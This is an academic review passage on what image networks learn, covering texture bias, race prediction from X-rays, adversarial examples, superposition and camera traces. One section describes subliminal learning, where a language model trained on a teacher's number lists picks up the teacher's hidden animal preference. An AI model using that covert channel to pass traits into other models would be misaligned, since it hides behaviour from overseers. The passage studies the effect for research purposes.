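The largest gap between two test sets was 28 percentage points, for the network trained on randomly filtered images. No gap exceeded 8 points on house numbers. A network with 92 layers did about as badly as the one with 200 layers.

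Jo and Bengio concluded that CNNs tend to learn surface statistics rather than high-level abstractions. The table supports the claim about surface statistics better than the claim about abstractions. The network trained on low-pass images got about 93 per cent of them right, so the slow waves contain nearly all the information the task needs, and a network can learn to use it. A network trained on ordinary photographs learns to depend on the fast waves too, perhaps because nothing in its training makes them unreliable. Training on all three versions almost closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this teaches a network anything more than superficial robustness to those filters. They may be right, but then it is hard to see what result would be evidence against their hypothesis.

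The test has two other weaknesses. Jo and Bengio showed examples of the filtered images to argue that people can recognise them, but didn't measure how well they do so. And deleting a wave removes both its amplitude and its phase, so we can't tell from the errors whether the network was using correlations between pairs of pixels or something more complicated.

### Shape against texture

Networks trained on photographs do badly on silhouettes and line drawings. They might need texture, or they might be failing because these pictures are unlike anything in their training. To separate these explanations, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018).

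They used style transfer, which adjusts a picture until it has the layout of one image and the texture of another. The method represents texture as a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of a network's features occurs together, averaged over all positions in the image. Texture in this sense is a second-order statistic of learned features rather than pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these pictures in 16 categories and showed each to people for 300 milliseconds. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture. On the same measure, ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1 per cent of the time, VGG-16 17.2 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2 per cent and AlexNet 42.9 per cent.

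The preference for texture came from the training images rather than the architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, it chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time. Ordinary ImageNet training gives a network little reason to use shape, because small patches are enough for much of the task. BagNet-9, a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't relate distant ones, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 per cent for a full ResNet-50. On the repainted photographs, a BagNet-9 trained on them reached only 10 per cent.

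### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the design. The borrowed textures also bring colour and pieces of shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which gives texture an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from every position. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

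One criticism of cue-conflict tests is that they measure which cue a network favors when two cues disagree, not which cue it needs. Suppose a network adds up evidence, with texture worth 3 points and shape worth 2. Shown a cat with elephant skin, it gives "elephant" 3 points and "cat" 2, so it answers "elephant". If someone smooths away the texture of an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and everything else gets 0, so the network answers correctly without texture, even though it always follows texture when the two cues conflict.

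Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object. To reduce texture, they smoothed the picture with a filter that preserves strong edges. Twenty people did the same task. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

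| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

On these figures, the basic ResNet-50 depends far more on what Burgert and colleagues call local shape than on texture. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, has almost the same profile as people. The pattern also depends on what the images show. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures performed much worse without texture, and many of those trained on medical images performed worst without colour.

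These results show that networks can often classify images correctly with less texture, but they don't refute the finding that networks tend to classify by texture when cues conflict. The results may also understate how much networks depend on texture. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter leaves about half the texture. Most of the test images were also among those a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and such images probably contain several good cues, so losing one matters less.

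The 28 per cent figure is hard to interpret too. The pieces in a 6 by 6 shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, and every boundary between them creates a false edge. If a network read texture through windows of 33 pixels, nearly all of those windows would contain a false edge, which might be why it failed. Some of what Burgert and colleagues count as local shape would also be texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, which includes small shapes that repeat, as in a wall of bottles. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, had warned that no one can separate shape from texture perfectly.

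### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the original conflict pictures are of poor quality. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture, and agreement on textures was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When CNNs could use all their labels, they named the correct shape for 4 per cent of the pictures and the correct texture for 21 per cent. The percentage of shape choices doesn't reveal such low accuracy, because a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

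Kim and colleagues built a new test from separate pictures of clean shapes, such as clocks, and clean textures, such as the surface of a strawberry. The test scores a network by how high it ranks the right answer among all the labels. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. Two families of large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. However, the cues no longer conflict, so the test measures how well a network recognises each one, not which it would follow if they did. They also chose categories and pictures to make both cues easy to recognise, so a score near 0.5 may partly reflect those choices.

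The two kinds of test give different results for adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images with tiny changes designed to fool it. Zhang and Zhu took pictures that their networks had classified correctly and repainted them in other styles. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarially trained networks still classified 15 to 21 per cent correctly, against 7 per cent for a standard network. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training didn't make networks better at recognising clean shapes. Both results make sense if the training makes networks less sensitive to changed textures without making them better at recognising shapes.

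Other work from 2026 is just as mixed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still mostly follow texture when cues conflict, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape. *BareBones* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text on shapes with all colour and texture removed, and describes a "Texture Bias Cliff". But *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that, even when textures were random, probes could separate objects from their backgrounds in the internal vectors of most recent models. This shows that shape is enough for this task, though the models may still use texture. Shape also includes how an object's parts are arranged, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) treats sensitivity to that arrangement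 as separate from texture bias.

Many older classifiers follow texture when it conflicts with shape, but they can still classify ordinary photographs with much of the texture removed. The newer models trained on captions or on very large collections use shape much more, so calling image networks in general texture-biased seems too simple.

### Race in X-rays

The medical case is harder because people can't see the cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict from an X-ray whether patients had reported their race as Black, Asian or White. Radiologists generally consider this impossible. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one, which makes the result more surprising.

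Networks predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 when the images came from the same source as the training images, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when they came from other sources. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random member of a racial group than to a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks also predicted race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks, though usually less well.

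Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by trying to predict race without the images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnosed diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. Black patients tend to have denser bones, which look brighter on an X-ray, so the researchers also capped the brightest pixel values in the images. The AUC for Black patients stayed around 0.95, although some information about bone may have remained.

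The researchers then filtered the X-rays. Low-pass filtering seriously reduced performance only when the image had become a crude blur. With high-pass filtering, performance stayed high even when the radiologists among the researchers could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. The information was also spread across the image, since a ninth of it was usually almost as good as the whole. Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

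*Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers trained new networks on the filtered images, whereas Jo and Bengio tested an ordinary network on filtered images. Training on one band of waves shows that some network can do the task with that band alone, but not that a network trained on complete X-rays uses it. When Gichoya and colleagues blurred only the test images, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72, so their original network probably depended on fine detail, or else couldn't cope with unfamiliar blur.

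Neither design shows what the network computes. A high-pass filtered X-ray might still contain the edges of ribs, the grain of the detector and the effects of the machine's sharpening software. Networks that measured any of these could produce the same curve as the filter removed more of the low frequencies. The filter narrows down which frequencies carry the information, but we need other evidence to find out what the network does with it.

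A simple pixel statistic explains part of the result. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced nearly 300,000 chest X-rays to the percentage of pixels at each level of grey, which removed all the structure in the images. A set of decision trees used these percentages to predict whether a patient was Black or White, or Black or not, with an AUC of up to 0.77, far above chance but well below 0.97. This shows that the image networks could gain something by counting grey levels, but it doesn't prove that they do.

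Grey levels depend on the patient's body, the exposure, the voltage and the machine. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that technical differences explained how networks predicted race, because networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment still predicted it well. But staff can use the same machine differently for different patients. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite later work in which technical settings, such as the direction from which staff took the X-ray, contributed a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026) likewise concludes that non-biological confounders drive much of the performance.

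Studies of other types of scan found similar results. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* (2024), networks predicted race very accurately from MRI scans of the heart, even after the researchers removed the heart from the images. The networks responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts, which small changes in scanning procedure may have caused. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction from ultrasound transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders. Acquisition settings therefore probably explain a substantial part of race prediction from chest X-rays, and body composition may explain another part.

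A network that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Gichoya and colleagues froze a network trained to find disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal vectors, which it did with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test on a diagnostic network they had trained more carefully, leaving out side views, keeping one image per patient and randomly varying the training images. Their AUC for race was only 0.64. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs made no difference to this AUC on images from the same source, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 on images from elsewhere, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. They also cite work in which race was about as easy to predict from the internal vectors of a network trained on everyday photographs as from those of one trained to diagnose a disease, so general-purpose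 image features must already carry much of the information about race.

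## Training on patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The change is usually too small for people to notice, as when a classifier mistook an altered photo of a panda for a gibbon. The standard way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a wrong answer, calculates how each pixel affects the network's loss for that answer, adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Whenever the total change exceeds a limit, ε, the attacker brings the image back within that limit.

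In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these failures occur because the changes alter patterns that help to predict what a photograph shows but that people can't see. Many researchers had instead explained the failures as flaws in the networks, such as overfitting to the training images. To test their proposal, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on images in which these patterns were almost the only useful cue.

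### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is a property of the input, whether or not a network computes it. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *ρ-useful* if its average agreement with the label is at least ρ, a positive number:

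E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is *γ-robustly useful* if the average agreement is still at least γ after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[inf_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here "inf" means the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first inequality for some ρ clearly above zero, but doesn't satisfy the second for any γ of zero or more. An adversary can therefore make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

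The earlier example with two pixels contains one feature of each kind. Class A has the mean (0.2, 0.4), class B has the mean (0.6, 0.5), and within each class the pixels have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05. If the classes are equally common, both pixels have a usefulness of 0.71, because the first differs more between the classes but also varies more within them. If an adversary can change either pixel by up to 0.1, the first pixel's usefulness falls to 0.35, so it is robust. The second pixel's usefulness falls to −0.71, because a change of 0.1 is enough to move each class's mean to where the other's was.

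Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using the second pixel, to which Fisher's discriminant gave four times the weight of the first. If the values follow bell curves, this discriminant gets about 8 per cent of images wrong, compared with 14 per cent for a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. But a total change of 0.10 moves an average image of class A to the discriminant's boundary, while reaching the nearest-mean classifier's boundary takes a change of 0.21. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for bell-shaped classes, training against an adversary makes the classifier act as if the variances were more equal, so it relies less on small, reliable differences.

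A brittle feature can still be easy to understand, as the brightness of a single pixel is. The "thus" is therefore unjustified when Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and "(thus) incomprehensible to humans". People may miss a pattern because it is faint, even if they could describe it in one sentence.

The definition is also too broad. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked at simple linear patterns in photographs of frogs and trucks, and found none that was both useful and fragile. The fine-grained patterns were fragile but not very useful. He could build features that were both by adding together many weak, fragile patterns, which gives the kind Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. But a mixture of a robust, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one also meets the definition, even though the part an adversary can reverse contains no information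 about the class.

### Learning from the wrong labels

The main experiment doesn't depend on the definition. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule. The rule takes the next class in the list, so that every frog becomes a "horse".
3. Use PGD to change the image, within the limit ε, so that the classifier answers t.
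4. Relabel the image as t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the limit on the total change was 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, that is about 0.009 each, or roughly two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect". The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary photographs:

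| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent. The fixed rule gives lower scores but stronger evidence, because a network that learned to recognise the visible frogs would learn to label them as horses, and would then misclassify nearly every ordinary photograph. To reach 43.7 per cent, the network must often have relied on the faint pattern rather than the visible object.

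With random relabelling, the visible objects do not predict the labels, but PGD can add faint traces of visible features that do. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the randomly relabelled images, the classifier scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so leakage explains some of the result for random relabelling. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing, and Goh found no evidence of leakage.

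Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why the new network's success implies a real signal in the data. Suppose the first classifier took a certain checkerboard pattern as a sign of horses, although the pattern has nothing to do with real horses. PGD would add a faint checkerboard to every image it was turning into a "horse". The new network would learn that checkerboards mean "horse", which would not help it classify real photographs of horses. Learning the added pattern can help only if the pattern is more common in ordinary photographs of horses than in those of other classes. The fixed rule also excludes Goh's mixed features as an explanation, because PGD could reverse only their useless part, and the new network would then link the useful part to the wrong class.

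Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a training set with the non-robust features removed. For each photograph, they recorded the last internal vector before the answer in an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted a different, randomly chosen photograph until it produced nearly the same vector in that network. The resulting images should contain what the robust network uses and little else that predicts the label. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way classified 85.4 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, and 48.2 per cent when an adversary could make changes of up to 0.25. Ordinary training on ordinary photographs gave 95.3 and 4.5 per cent, and training on images built from a standard network instead gave 87.7 and 0.8 per cent.

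So changing only the training images can make a network much less fragile, but the separation of robust from non-robust features was far from complete. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and allowed changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel value. The network trained on "robust" images was only 2.0 per cent accurate under these changes, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. They found that these images still contain non-robust features.

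### Attacks that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples do exploit quirks of a particular network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that PGD might make a photograph of a dog slightly bluer so that the network labels it "aeroplane", because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid adding such clues, he trained ten more networks and looked for changes that fooled the original network but not the other ten. His attacks succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time on the original network, but only 1.7 per cent of the time on a newly trained one. Ordinary PGD attacks succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time on the original network and 82.5 per cent on the new one.

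He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on his perturbed images classified 2.8 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 33.2 per cent for one trained on images made with ordinary PGD. His network had learned from the visible objects, so it gave the shifted label ("horse" for a frog) 70.8 per cent of the time.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples rely on useful features, and that removing the quirks therefore won't make networks robust. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. In the original experiment, they had trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Nakkiran's attacks fit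 the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks learn nothing from them.

Nakkiran also made a dataset in which the simplest pixel statistic, average brightness, solves the task. Each image is either all black or all white, with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of image apart even after an adversary changed every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet18 until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer for almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels. A network can therefore learn a more complicated computation even when average brightness is enough for the task.

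Crawford and colleagues propose a measure of how much an attack relies on patterns in the data. They train four more networks from different random starting weights and average their outputs on the original and perturbed images. They then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical distance for real photographs of the original and target classes. A score near 0 suggests an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to the network under attack. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond to the perturbed image almost as they do to a real image of the target class.

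On CIFAR-10, many successful attacks that made very small changes were bugs, while most that made larger changes used data features. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts also separated the two kinds. After these edits, ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95.1 per cent of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues think most attacks lie on a spectrum between the two. Their score might misclassify a quirk as a data feature if every network with the same architecture develops that quirk. Training a network on the perturbed images and testing it on natural ones is still the more direct test.

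Even that test doesn't show that the useful pattern is invisible in ordinary photographs. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbing any images. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1 per cent of test images correctly, and labelled the training images with its answers. He then kept only the 18,768 images it had got wrong. A new network trained on these images, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7 per cent of the ordinary test images correctly. Wallace concluded that both experiments are indirect forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

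Engstrom and colleagues agreed that features pass from one network to another, but thought this supported their argument, because passing on features that were useless on ordinary photographs wouldn't help. They suggested that the half-trained network might have labelled a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, and that the new network then learned to link green with frogs. In that case, the transmitted feature would be a colour that anyone can see. PGD could also encode this link as a tint too faint to notice.

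### Shortcuts, or parts of ordinary objects

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features mostly don't help other kinds of training, though they might be expected to if they are real properties of photographs. Using the same method as Ilyas and colleagues, they built one training set from a robust classifier and another from a standard one. They trained classifiers on these images, and also trained networks by three methods that don't use labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise.

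For each network, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the class from the network's internal vectors. They then divided its accuracy by that of a probe on a network trained on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four training methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, networks trained to match altered copies of an image scored 0.78 for robust features and 0.07 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

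This limits how general the features are, but doesn't refute the claim that they predict labels. Engstrom and colleagues had already said that only some architectures might be able to learn them. The comparison also puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. The images in the non-robust set look like randomly chosen photographs with a faint pattern added. A network that learns without labels gains little from encoding that pattern, because the visible object is much more useful for filling in a patch or removing noise. The low scores might therefore show only that the pattern is faint, not that it is an artefact.

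Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that people use, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than to unrelated artefacts in the dataset. To test this, they trained networks on perturbed and relabelled images, from which the networks should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks should have done no better than chance.

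With random relabelling, the networks scored between 21 and 23 per cent on most of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10 per cent. With the fixed rule, which controls for leakage, they scored only 11 to 14 per cent. The fixed rule gave a more convincing 22 to 25 per cent on ImageNet with nine classes, where chance is about 11 per cent. But Crawford and colleagues' later finding weakens this test, because if rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, a network that uses only those features could beat chance without any overlap. Springer and colleagues also found that attacks designed against robust classifiers transfer to other networks better than attacks designed against standard ones. Overlapping features would explain this, since a change that fools a robust classifier would also alter patterns that standard networks use.

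### Interference as the cause

A rival explanation is superposition inside the network. The false readings it causes matter little on natural images, because few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many at once. Suppose the direction for "gibbon" overlaps with those of 100 unrelated features by 0.05 each, and the adversary can raise any feature by at most 0.1. Raising the gibbon feature directly adds 0.1 to its reading. Raising the other 100 features as well adds another 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The change would look like noise because it would consist mostly of small changes to features unrelated to gibbons.

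Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in three experiments. The first two used a toy network that has to squeeze 100 features through 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

- They varied how rarely the features occurred, because rarer features lead the network to use more superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. There was one dip, where features had arranged themselves in pairs pointing in opposite directions.
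- They trained the toy networks against adversarial examples. This reduced superposition, and interference between features was about half as strong in the robust network they examined as in the standard one.
- They took versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their internal vectors. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct the vectors.

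The third result is indirect because nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network. Gorton and Lewis treated good reconstruction as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't think of another reason for the improvement, but robust training changes much else about a network. They also couldn't alter superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed. As further support, they report that PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128.

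Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out exactly which attack should succeed. Their artificial task gives a network several pieces of evidence for each class and asks which class has the largest total. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If the matrix W maps the input into that layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions that read out classes j and k, then the best small change for turning j into k is proportional to

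Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

PGD found almost the same changes without using the formula. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosine similarity between PGD's changes and the formula's was 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept the classes apart, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Superposition is therefore sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, since other weaknesses can also produce them. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

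They also found that correlations in the data affect how networks arrange features. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between them. When correlations tied all the classes together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred. Transfer therefore doesn't prove that an attack adds a useful input pattern, because similar data can also give two networks similar interference.

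The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues forced a vision transformer to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two dimensions, interference in the last layer predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 59 per cent of images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16, which accounts for under 3 per cent of the variation. In networks with no set limit on dimensions, the correlation rose again when large weights were strongly penalised, because this made the networks use fewer dimensions.

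Superposition explains the relabelling experiment less well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they don't test this. If an attack strengthened only features unrelated to horses, a new network would learn to link those features with "horse", and it is hard to see why that would help it recognise real horses. At least part of the change is probably a pattern that real horses have. Interference could still explain why the whole change looks like noise. This is a problem for Freiesleben's argument, which takes such noise as the main evidence that networks have non-human concepts, because many ordinary features, each changed a little, could also produce it.

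### A preference passed on through numbers

Language models can also learn things from data that looks irrelevant to people. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait generates unrelated text, and a "student" trained on that text acquires the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied when this happens, mainly using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They told the teacher that it loved cats, or another animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators. Then they trained a student on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

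Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. Nief and colleagues then trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The figure rose to as much as 50.4 per cent with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which identifies the model as Qwen, and to 97.9 per cent with an instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. The rise depended on using the same instruction in training and testing. The model trained with the ChatGPT instruction mentioned wolves in only 0.9 per cent of its answers when tested with the Qwen instruction.

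The effect also depends on the training method. LoRA, which adapts a model using fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and adds a correction whose *rank* limits how flexible it can be. Preferences for cats passed on best at rank 8 and those for eagles at rank 64, while those for dolphins didn't pass on at all. The effect faded at very high ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They therefore call it an artefact of LoRA, though their results apply only to the open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it adapts those models for customers.

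Subliminal learning and the relabelling experiment both pass information through patterns that people don't notice, but only the relabelling experiment is evidence about natural data. In that experiment, a new network learns from perturbed photographs and then recognises objects in ordinary ones, so the pattern must occur in ordinary photographs. In subliminal learning, the numbers carry the signal only because a particular model produced them, so a student that learns from them to like wolves has discovered nothing about wolves or numbers. The teacher and student in Nief and colleagues' design also start as the same model, so the signal may depend on associations that only they share. The relabelling experiment works between different architectures that start from separate random weights.

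Nief and colleagues found roughly where the trait enters the student. Switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the opening instruction restored most of the effect, and switching it on everywhere else removed most of it. Applying the correction only in the early layers was enough to produce the effect. At ranks below 64, keeping only the strongest direction in each LoRA correction was also enough. Copying the outputs of these early layers into an unmodified model could also make it favour the animal.

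### What the new network has learned

The relabelling experiments offer no comparable result, since they measure only the new network's answers. They show that some pattern within the limit ε predicts the classes in ordinary photographs and that a network can learn to use it. The pattern could be a slight tint, fine texture, part of a whisker or a correlation among thousands of pixels. Fine detail is plausible because Hendrycks and Gilmer, in an exchange with Engstrom and colleagues, reported that networks can learn to classify images from the fast waves alone. But Goh's frog and truck patterns suggest that no single fine wave would help much, so a network would have to combine many of them.

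As with the grafted statistics, we can't tell from a network's answers whether it represents the pattern along one direction or many, and two networks trained on the same perturbed images might represent it differently. Ilyas and colleagues nonetheless argue that explanations of a network can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while it relies on non-robust features. That would be true if nobody could describe the pattern, but somebody who found a faint tint could explain it briefly.

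## Camera and compression traces in large image models

Cameras and image software leave faint patterns in the pixels of a photograph. A lens focuses each colour slightly differently, a sensor adds noise, and JPEG compression rounds off fine detail. Such a pattern is a *metadata trace* because it reveals information that an image file often lists in its metadata, such as the camera model. The networks described here receive only the pixels, not the metadata. Unlike the patterns in the relabelling experiments, these traces have known sources, and researchers can add some of them at will.

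### Colour fringes and the position of a patch

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, came across a camera trace by accident. They showed a network two square patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch came from. They hoped this would teach the network about objects without labels, since knowing that a cat's ears are above its nose helps with the task. To stop the network from just following lines from one patch to the next, they left a gap between the patches and randomly shifted each one by a few pixels.

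Some patches had internal vectors that matched those of patches from the same position in other photographs, whatever the patches showed. The cause was chromatic aberration. In some cameras, the green part of the image comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, which leaves green and magenta fringes along edges. The fringes depend on where an edge lies relative to the centre of the lens, so a network that detects them can tell where each patch came from and solve the puzzle trivially.

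To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the difference between green and magenta from every pixel. If x holds the pixel's red, green and blue values and a = (−1, 2, −1), the new pixel is

x − (a · x ÷ 6) a

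For a greenish pixel (0.4, 0.7, 0.4), a · x is 0.6, so the formula subtracts (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1) and leaves grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A magenta pixel (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) becomes the same grey. This change raised the error to 0.321, so the fringes had been reducing it. The remaining advantage over guessing might come from other clues, such as sky near the top, or from picking out the best tenth of the images.

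Replacing two of the three colours with noise worked about as well. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2018), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, point out that a network trained this way never receives the colours together, which makes it hard to learn colour patterns such as those that distinguish birds. They instead blurred the colour and left the brightness sharp, which hides the fringes. People often can't tell the blurred patches from the originals.

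Doersch and colleagues were surprised by the low-level computation their network had learned. But it is easy to understand once somebody points it out, and an engineer who wanted to locate a patch could have designed it.

### What released encoders retain

The patch puzzle rewarded the network for using the fringes. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained for general purposes also retain traces of how an image was taken or processed. They studied 47 released *encoders*, networks that turn an image into a vector for other programs to use. Of these, 24 had learned from images with captions (versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), 11 from ImageNet's class labels, and 12 from images alone (such as DINOv2). They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear probe to predict this metadata from the vectors.

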